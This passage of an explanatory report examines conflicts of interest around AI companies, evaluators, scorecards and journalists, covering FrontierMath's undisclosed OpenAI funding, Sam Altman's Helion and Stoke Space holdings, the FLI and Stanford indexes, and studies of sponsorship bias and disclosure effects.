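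The promise to keep ownership is the most valuable, because the others affect only what people know. If Epoch AI had owned the FrontierMath problems, it could have sold the same access to Google or Anthropic, and OpenAI's funding would have given it no advantage over them. A company will probably pay less for a benchmark that its rivals can also use, so Epoch AI may have given up some income by making this promise.

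These rules did not apply to FrontierMath itself. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set, Tier 4, and Sevilla confirmed that OpenAI would be the only AI company with access to that set too. He acknowledged that the arrangement "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". The benchmark's page now states that OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to part of it, neither of which was disclosed at launch. The page also links to a statement on conflicts of interest.

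Sevilla also said that Epoch AI would learn a lot from testing models before their release, but that it worried non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing the results. Its experience with OpenAI's permission clause probably made that worry more concrete.

Sevilla's post also describes ties through former staff. Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for training AI to do people's jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder of Epoch AI, runs Apollo Research. If former employees want to make money from work they did at Epoch AI, it may negotiate a fair price with them. The link to Mechanize may matter to readers of Epoch AI's research on automation, but the post does not say whether the two organisations have such an agreement.

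### What OpenAI's directors did not know about Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. Part of the complaint concerned his start-up investments. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that the directors had been uneasy about how little they knew of them. Some who voted to remove him felt they could not judge how he might gain from the deals he pursued for OpenAI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises the Journal's report.

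Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024, for example, that Altman had never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) noted that he had given up control of the fund the month before she spoke. Toner had a reason to defend her vote, and legally owning a fund is different from profiting from it. Still, directors are poorly placed to supervise a chief executive who doesn't tell them he owns a fund with the company's name on it.

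Former directors repeated their wider complaint about Altman at the Musk trial in 2026. They testified that they had removed him over concerns about his honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Their account had changed little in more than two years.

The new board set up an audit committee and stricter rules on conflicts of interest. In 2024, the Journal investigated Altman's holdings and valued them at $2.8 billion or more. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, responded that the "fully independent audit committee reviews all potential conflicts" involving directors and officers. He added that Altman had consistently followed the company's policies and been open about his investments, Quartz reported. OpenAI did not publish the policies, so outsiders could not tell what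 they required.

### The Helion proposal

The Journal's April 2026 report centred on Helion Energy, the fusion company in which Altman is a major shareholder. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a funding round of up to $1 billion, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

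Altman owned roughly a third of Helion. If the round had gone ahead at a $35 billion valuation, his stake would have risen from about $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion, a paper gain of nearly $9 billion, or about $17 for every dollar OpenAI invested. He could hardly have sold the shares at that price, but he could have borrowed against them. The Journal reported that he had already pledged start-up shares as security for a JPMorgan credit line, which he used to make further investments.

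Altman took no part in OpenAI's formal decisions on Helion. According to GeekWire, he said in court that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", which leaves out the proposal itself. Staff then had to assess an investment that they knew their chief executive wanted and stood to profit from. Some doubted Helion's technology. Some also avoided an internal channel for discussing the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court, so OpenAI probably had fewer candid objections in writing than it should have.

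OpenAI turned down the investment, which is good evidence that its safeguards, or at least its staff, could resist Altman. It instead signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Altman testified that he knew of an agreement in March 2026 but was not familiar with the details, which is what should happen when a recusal works.

The power agreement could still benefit Altman, because Helion has cited it in talks with possible investors. There is also reason for some scepticism about the agreement's size. In March, reports put OpenAI's guaranteed share at 12.5% of Helion's output, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*. If that share is 50 gigawatts, Helion, which has yet to sell any power, would have to produce 400 gigawatts by 2035, close to a third of the present generating capacity of the United States.

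Without OpenAI's money, Helion cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. Thrive Capital, also a major investor in OpenAI, was expected to lead the round. Even at this lower valuation, Altman's stake would be worth around $4.5 billion.

Sam Altman left Helion's board in March and wrote that he would "still be recused from negotiations" because he kept his financial interest. That sounds broader than the recusal he described in court two months later, though he may have been talking about different deals. Neither recusal covers OpenAI's general plans for energy. Altman testified that he spent a "huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this while chairing Helion. Any plan that assumes an enormous need for new electricity makes a company like Helion more attractive, even if nobody mentions its name.

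He defended his part in the Reddit deal more fully, saying that the talks had begun as mediation under threat of legal action and that the board asked him to join because he had the most context. This is a reasonable explanation for one deal, but a chief executive will very often have the most context, so a recusal that can be set aside for that reason will seldom apply.

### Stoke Space and the unpublished rules

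The Journal also reported that in the summer of 2025 Altman proposed that OpenAI buy the rocket company Stoke Space or take a controlling stake in it, partly to build data centres in space. His family's investment office held shares in Stoke, and nobody had reported this before. Some of OpenAI's directors did not know about the talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026). People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active.

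The directors' ignorance is hard to reconcile with Taylor's assurance that the audit committee reviews all potential conflicts. The committee may have known when the other directors did not, or the rules may require a review only once a deal is close to signing. In the second case, Altman could open talks with a company he part-owns and decide for himself when to mention it. The written policy would probably show which explanation is right.

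Taylor's published response in April praised Altman as "uniquely qualified" to lead the company but did not describe the policy. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI to provide all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and a briefing on the audit committee, by 22 May. OpenAI does not appear to have made the policies public since then.

The committee's letter takes its account of the Helion proposal, the board's worries and the nervous employees from the Journal, so it adds political pressure but no new evidence. The summaries in other outlets also come from the Journal's report, and copying has introduced mistakes. Wallstreetcn, for example, gives Helion's earlier valuation as $540 million instead of $5.4 billion, which doesn't fit the sixfold rise to $35 billion that it also reports. The trial confirmed Altman's stake and the 2024 agreement with Helion, but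 the $500 million proposal still seems to rest on the Journal's unnamed sources.

Nobody outside OpenAI has a full list of Altman's holdings. The court exhibit covered only nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, while press reports put his investments in the hundreds. In June 2026 the Journal counted more than 80 companies, at least ten of which had deals with OpenAI or were discussing them, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). That Chinese article is otherwise too sensational to rely on. OpenAI's stock-market filing may reveal more, but the company can keep it confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

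### Whether shares in OpenAI would have been better

Altman used to cite his lack of OpenAI shares as a sign of his motives. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he now thinks he should have taken shares, as Greg Brockman advised, and that he called his decision a "big trust-destroying thing".

He is probably right about the trust. Listed companies usually pay their chief executives largely in shares and limit their outside investments, so that they gain when the company does. Altman gains nothing directly from a rise in OpenAI's value, but he can gain billions if OpenAI signs a contract with Helion. His salary, about $66,000 in 2024, doesn't change this.

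Owning OpenAI shares would have given Altman a different conflict. An executive with $30 billion in OpenAI stock, like Brockman, has little reason to favour an outside supplier but a strong reason to keep releasing products. People who worry mainly about self-dealing should prefer Brockman's position, while those who worry mainly about unsafe releases might well prefer Altman's, provided he sold his outside holdings. He could also have put the holdings into a blind trust, where an independent manager makes decisions without telling the owner, but that would work badly for Helion because Altman would still know he had started with a third of the company.

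### The OpenAI Files

Some of this material was public before the trial. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online dossier on the company's restructuring, leadership, safety practices and conflicts of interest. They compiled it largely from press reports, legal papers and company documents that were already public.

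A dossier like this saves readers much searching and can expose contradictions between statements made years apart. But it proves little beyond what its sources already proved, and its compilers chose what to include with a critical purpose. They said they had received no money or help from OpenAI's competitors, which mattered because Musk, who owns one of them, was suing OpenAI at the time.

### What a case can and cannot establish

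FrontierMath shows that a research group with a public commitment to informing people left a funder undisclosed for six weeks, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Working out a rate would require knowing the total number of hidden ties, including those nobody has found. Ten known cases would mean about fifty in all if outsiders discover one hidden tie in five, or about five hundred if they discover one in fifty. There seems to be no good way at present to choose between such figures.

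Unusual circumstances also helped bring the known cases to light. FrontierMath had dozens of outside contributors whose confidentiality agreements covered the problems but not the sponsor, so they were free to complain. A small evaluator whose whole staff had signed strict agreements would have had no such critics. The lack of similar stories about METR or Apollo Research is therefore weak evidence in their favour. They may have nothing to hide, or they may be better at keeping secrets because their work requires it.

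Both main cases involve OpenAI, but this does not show that its rivals behave better. OpenAI has a wealthy co-founder who sued it, former directors who fell out with its chief executive, and probably more reporters following it than any other AI company. Anthropic's founders have stayed together, and few people with inside knowledge have had a reason to speak against them. The leaked draft of Anthropic's S-1 was an exception, and Anthropic published most of what it contained about a month later.

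Individual cases show how an omission works, which tells outsiders what to ask about next. Before 2025 few people would have thought to ask Epoch AI whether a contract stopped it from naming a funder. After it emerged that one had, a forum member suggested asking every AI safety organisation the same question and letting it answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". If an organisation that would normally say "no" answered "can't reply", that would suggest it had signed such a contract.

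Organisations might get round this by copying METR, which has a rule against confirming that it lacks access to a model. An organisation that applied the same rule to funders would answer "can't reply" every time, even with nothing to hide. The question would work only if most organisations agreed to answer it honestly, and organisations willing to do that could also agree never to sign a clause like OpenAI's.

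### Journalists' own ties

Reporters decide which of these stories the public hears, and they have commercial ties too. Transformer, the AI news site that reported on Anthropic employees' plans to give away their wealth, publishes unusually specific rules about its own ties in its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025).

Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds many of the organisations Transformer covers. It says its funders do not choose, review or influence its stories. It does not accept advertising or payment from companies for coverage, pays its own travel costs, and refuses gifts worth more than about $50. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI, but they may hold broad index funds.

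A reporter with a serious conflict of interest, such as a spouse who works at an AI company, may not cover that company directly but may write about its competitors if the article discloses the conflict. Disclosure matters because a critical article about OpenAI could help Anthropic, and a reporter married to an Anthropic employee would benefit from that as much as from a flattering article about Anthropic.

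Transformer's rules do not cover friendships, although Coefficient Giving, which funds it, includes close friends in the rules for its own staff. Friendships may matter a good deal in a field where many researchers, funders and reporters know each other, but a rule covering them would be hard to apply, and nearly every article might need a notice. Freelance reporters are exempt from Transformer's ban on shares. They must tell their editor about any conflict, and the editor decides whether readers should know.

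Transformer discloses the relationship when it reports on its funders or interviews someone who works for them. The main gap is that its rules do not require a notice on stories about other organisations that depend on Coefficient, such as Epoch AI and Redwood Research. A reporter might be slower to investigate a fellow grantee, or more likely to treat it as a natural source of expert comment. There is no evidence that this has happened at Transformer, which raised awkward questions about Coefficient in an article on Anthropic's donors and disclosed the funding there. Adding a line to stories about fellow grantees would take little effort.

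Larger news organisations have ties to the developers. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, has a deal that lets OpenAI use its journalism. The Journal still published the reports on Altman's investments, but, as with evaluators, readers can only see what a newspaper chose to publish. TechRepublic, which published Crouse's article on o3's score, says it may earn money from vendors through links and sponsorships. It says this may affect where products appear on the site, but not what its reviews say about them.

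## Research on company scorecards, sponsorship bias and the effects of disclosure

Reporters usually look into one company at a time, while researchers can ask many companies the same questions and compare the answers. Researchers can also count how often sponsored studies favour the sponsor, or run experiments in which they decide who gets paid and who has to disclose the payment.

### Ownership in the AI Safety Index

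In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine developers from A to F. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 items in six areas. The experts grade the areas that suit their expertise, and the institute averages their grades. In the July edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

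Only one of the 37 items deals mainly with ownership. It covers whether a company's legal structure, owners and directors' duties let it put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure. The other three items in the governance area are about whistleblowing, so the governance grades (B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind) only partly reflect ownership. The experts can weight items as they like, but if they weighted all items in an area equally, ownership would make up one twenty-fourth of a company's overall score. Raising the ownership item from an F to an A would then add about 0.17 points, less than half the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

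The experts also had little evidence to go on. For six of the nine companies, the entry on ownership is little more than the words "for-profit company". The entry on Anthropic, which the institute carried over from summer 2025, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust and relies on Anthropic's own announcements. It leaves out Amazon's and Google's shares in the company and its commitments to buy computing power from them. The experts graded the companies in June, almost five months before Anthropic published its S-1, so they could not have read the trust agreement. Anthropic's B is therefore not a finding about its investors or suppliers.

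In one of its whistleblowing items, the institute scored company policies from 0 to 10 on whether they protect staff who report deliberate deception of outside evaluators, regulators or the public. Anthropic, Google and Meta got 10, and OpenAI got 2. The item covers only written rules, and the experts marked Meta down elsewhere for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic.

### What developers told the index about evaluators' pay

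The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. This year it asked about each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to the developer, and whether the evaluator depended on the developer commercially. The answers are more useful than the grades for studying commercial ties, because they can be compared with the evaluators' own notes.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. It listed METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. Neither list includes Apollo Research, SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, or the security firm Irregular, although OpenAI did say that these three had no governance ties to it. All three probably took fees. OpenAI did not explain whether any of them depends on it commercially, and Apollo names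 no clients in its published norms, so outsiders learned more about Apollo's tie to OpenAI from OpenAI than from Apollo.

OpenAI also gives evaluators free credits for using its models, and does not regard these as a financial incentive because evaluators use them mainly for the tests. That explains how METR can appear on the list without financial ties. METR is stricter and treats free model use as a conflicting incentive. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators too. It says it checks their independence and that payment never depends on their conclusions, but it did not say how much it pays or answer separately for each evaluator. Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, named Britain's AI Security Institute as a tester but left the question about ties blank.

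Meta's answer shows a weakness of surveys. The institute asked whether companies had commissioned independent organisations, meaning ones with no financial or governance ties to the company, to test their models before release. Meta answered yes and listed Scale AI first. Scale AI did not meet the survey's definition, because Meta had bought about half of it in 2025. Others on Meta's list, such as Apollo Research, may well have qualified. The grading sheet lists Scale AI without comment and records the evaluators' financial independence as "not specified". Illinois's law SB 315 will be stricter. It requires yearly audits from 2028, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

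The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that merely publishes little about them.

### Commercial items in the Stanford index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers out of 100, giving one point for each listed fact a developer had made public. Two members of the team scored every item separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond before publication, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

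IBM got 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 40.69. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. The paper gives two scores for Anthropic (46 and 43) and two for Meta (31 and 28), but the published average is correct only if the higher figures are used.

None of the 100 items concerns shareholders, board seats or investors' rights. Several do cover other commercial ties:

| Fact the developer had to publish | Developers that earned the point, out of 13 |
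|---|---|
| Who supplied the computing power | 9 |
| The main channels through which it distributes the model | 9 |
| Which outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| How it gives free credits to outside researchers | 5 |
| Whether it gives some outsiders special access | 2 |
| What the model cost to build | 2 |
| Where its licensed data came from | 1 |

The five companies that named their contracted evaluators were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google and Meta scored zero on this item but named several evaluators in the safety survey a few months later, so a low score can go out of date quickly.

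A missing point also doesn't prove secrecy. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in the 2024 edition and named none in 2025, although its use of Microsoft was widely known. Anthropic earned no points for computing, although it had announced its cloud partnership with Amazon two years earlier. The item probably requires a statement about the particular model under review, in which case a general announcement would not count.

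When a contract forbids a developer to publish a fact, the scorers sensibly still award the point in most cases if the developer makes the restriction clear. If Epoch AI had done this when it launched FrontierMath, readers would have known that a contract stopped it from naming a funder.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare because 55 of the items were new in 2025, only nine were unchanged, and the mix of companies changed. Still, seven of the nine companies assessed in both years scored lower in 2025, which suggests that some of the fall was real. Scores also reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the Stanford team compiled.

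Like the safety index, the Stanford index measures what companies publish. A developer that named the wrong cloud supplier would earn the same point as one that named the right one, unless a scorer knew of the error. Neither index covers METR, Apollo Research or any other evaluator, and Wan and colleagues deliberately exclude nonprofit developers. No regular scorecard seems to cover commercial disclosure by evaluators or funders.

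### The scorers' own ties

The Future of Life Institute grades companies and also campaigns on AI risk. Its largest known gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, but the F it gave his company xAI suggests that his gift has earned little favourable treatment.

The institute has a closer tie through its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic and is the main funder of SaferAI. The institute took its items on safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence. Anthropic came first in that area with a B-. In describing the index's methods, the institute praises SaferAI's expertise but does not mention Tallinn's investment in Anthropic.

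There are good reasons to doubt that this tie decided the grades. The experts did the scoring, and the institute says it chose them partly for their lack of conflicts of interest. They were also hard on Anthropic, and one wrote that its retreat from earlier commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Still, the institute could easily have added a line about Tallinn so that readers could weigh the tie for themselves.

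The institute has a stake in policy as well. Companies can earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing the October 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. A company that sincerely disagreed with the statement could lose marks, though endorsement is one of ten items in its area.

The Stanford team's paper has an unusually full conflict-of-interest statement that goes through the authors by name. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and a colleague reviewed his earlier work. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which runs open models for customers. This is relevant because the team found that developers of open models publish more on average. The team also used Anthropic's Claude to search for information about six companies, including Anthropic, and checked the results by hand.

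The research centre behind the index is part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which takes money from technology companies and other donors. Readers can't tell from the authors' affiliations whether any of that money supports the index.

### What sponsorship does to results in medicine

The effect of sponsorship on research is easiest to see in medicine, where there are thousands of comparable trials. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, is the standard review, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

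The reviewers reported risk ratios, where 1 would mean that sponsored and other studies reached favourable results equally often. The ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) for results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) for favourable overall conclusions. At a ratio of 1.27, if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers could not tell whether results on harms differed, because the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

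Trial quality did not explain the gap between sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies did about as well on most standard checks and somewhat better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias, if it is one, probably comes from choices those checks miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the gap could also be innocent, because companies may mostly fund trials of drugs that already look promising. Sponsored studies tended to draw conclusions more favourable than their data, and their conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83.

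Some other fields report bigger effects with much less certainty. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a 2007 analysis of nutrition studies in which the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were seven times as high for fully industry-funded work as for work with no industry money. An odds ratio looks larger than a risk ratio when favourable results are common. The confidence interval ran from a little over 1 to about 46.

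The figure of 1.27 from drug trials does not transfer to AI evaluation. A drug trial has an agreed question and a rival treatment, while an evaluator often invents its own test. It is also harder to tell which result a developer wants, since a finding that a model is very good at hacking raises safety concerns but also advertises the model's abilities. In both fields, it still seems useful to check who chose the test, because even a careful and honest test can flatter the sponsor if the sponsor had a say in which test to run.

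### Company money in AI research

Research on AI has so far measured how much company money there is and how often authors declare it, which is easier than measuring its effects. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers are growing in number and influence. These papers increasingly cite one another and cite unfunded work less. The authors worry about companies' control over research topics. They did not compare how favourable the results of funded and unfunded papers were. Funding may make papers more influential, but influential papers may also attract funding.

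*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that researchers often fail to declare industry funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, so outsiders can compare the company's list with declarations in journals. The 2025 paper identifies several articles that acknowledged industry funding but declared no competing interests. In several other cases, academics with substantial funding from a company had edited or reviewed research relevant to it. The paper attributes this mostly to the norms of the field and to researchers who consider their own ties unimportant. That seems plausible, since researchers who wanted to hide the funding would be unlikely to acknowledge it in the same article.

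The same authors point out that journals routinely exempt company research from the ethics approval they require of university studies, which may matter more than missing declarations. Companies can therefore publish experiments on people that independent scientists may not be allowed to repeat.

Policy articles can also omit their authors' commercial ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a 2024 article on AI policy left out the company roles of five of its 17 authors. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of AI companies that new rules might affect. These roles were public, but a busy official reading the article probably would not have looked them up. The article's lead author, Rishi Bommasani, also leads the Stanford index, which has a much fuller disclosure statement. The difference suggests that what authors disclose depends a good deal on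 what is customary for each kind of document.

These findings apply directly to AI safety organisations, whose staff publish in the same places and often move between the same employers. But the findings concern whether authors declare their ties, and a missing declaration is not evidence that anyone changed a result.

### Whether paid evaluators give softer verdicts

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether paid AI evaluators report more favourable results than unpaid ones. The Future of Life Institute describes payment by developers as a limit on evaluators' independence, but did not compare the verdicts of paid and unpaid evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* comes closest by matching evaluations with funders, but this is only the first step of such a test.

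There may be too few AI evaluations for now to test statistically whether payment biases them. Suppose 50% of unpaid evaluations were favourable and paid ones were favourable more often by the same ratio as in medicine, or about 64% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 200 evaluations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found only about 166 outside evaluations in all, so a test on that sample could easily miss a bias as strong as the one in medicine.

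A direct comparison on a single model is more practical, and the testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to one. Irregular tested the model's hacking abilities, as did the American and British government institutes, which have no financial ties to OpenAI. SecureBio and the American institute both tested its biological abilities. If all of them had run one agreed test and published their full results, readers could have compared the findings of paid and unpaid testers. Instead, they used their own methods, some of the government findings stayed private, and OpenAI had the final say on what appeared in its system card.

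Some of the best evidence on paid evaluators comes from an experiment in pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers randomly divided several hundred factories into two groups. In one, factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had some readings taken again as a check. They later added a bonus for accuracy.

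Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, and the repeat measurements were often higher. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the common pool and how much from the repeat measurements.

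The emissions audit experiment is stronger support for a common fund for AI evaluation than anything in the drug literature, because the auditors' job was much like an evaluator's. The main difference is that an emission reading has a correct value that somebody else can check, which is usually not true of a judgement that a developer's safety argument is sound. The experiment also provides no evidence that METR's refusal of fees works better than Apollo's practice of charging market rates, because none of the auditors relied on donations.

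### The coin-jar experiment

If payment biases an evaluator, a funding note might let readers correct for the bias. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using jars of coins.

The researchers paired people as estimators and advisers. The estimators saw jars of money briefly from a distance, guessed how much was in each, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could examine the jars closely, and sent the estimators a suggested value for each one. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator was accurate and others more when the estimator guessed high, which gave the second group a conflict of interest. In half of the pairs with a conflict, the estimators learned about it, and the advisers knew that they had.

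Disclosure made the advice worse. On average, advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $16.50, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24.

The estimators discounted the advice they knew to be biased, but not enough. Disclosure led them to subtract almost $3 more from the advice, but the advisers had added $4. As a result, the estimators' guesses averaged about $18 when they had heard about the conflict and about $17 when they had not. Estimators earned less when they knew of the conflict, and advisers earned more.

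The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also act as a moral licence, making advisers feel freer to serve their own interest once they have given fair warning. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found the same pattern in estimates of house prices.

Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) also found, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest, but some felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they heard about the conflict from someone other than the adviser or could decide in private.

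Most of this research is only an analogy for AI evaluators. The advisers in the jar research were mostly strangers to the people they advised and faced no later consequences for a bad guess. METR and Apollo, however, need people to believe their next report. Colleagues also review their work, and other researchers can test a model once it is public. The jar research is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator will exaggerate because it has published its funding.

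The estimators' difficulty applies much better to AI safety organisations' disclosures. The estimators knew which way the advice was biased but could not tell by how much. A reader who learns that OpenAI is a client of Epoch AI, or that METR receives free tokens, but not the value of either arrangement, is in much the same position.

### When disclosure has improved behaviour

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose it, or could choose to, turned it down more often, apparently because they wanted to be able to say they had none. Their advice was better as a result.

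This is probably the most useful disclosure finding for AI safety organisations, because they can choose many of their ties. METR's refusal of donations from developers' employees is consistent with it, and so is Epoch AI's promise, after the FrontierMath affair, to keep ownership of its future benchmarks. Neither case proves that publicity was the cause. The effect should be weaker for ties that an organisation can't avoid, such as an evaluator's access to models.

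Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish biased advisers at some cost to themselves. AI evaluators face few formal penalties, though their reputations would suffer if anyone could show they were too lenient. Sah later found, in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), that disclosure could make advice less biased where advisers had a strong norm of putting the client first. An evaluator's norms may therefore matter as much as its funding page, although it is hard to say who the client is when an evaluator takes a developer's money and works for the public.

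Disclosure may also leave readers' judgements unchanged. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which a medical journal's reviewers rated papers about the same whether or not they saw the authors' conflicts. Other readers may discount good research too heavily. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) found that doctors who read invented summaries of drug trials trusted company-funded trials less, and marked down rigorous trials about as much as weak ones.

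Officials might ignore a note about Apollo's fees, or they might dismiss a careful Apollo report along with a careless one from another organisation. Either reaction could harm an evaluator. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with AI evaluations. Researchers would need two versions of one report, only one of which states who paid, and a few hundred officials or journalists to read them.
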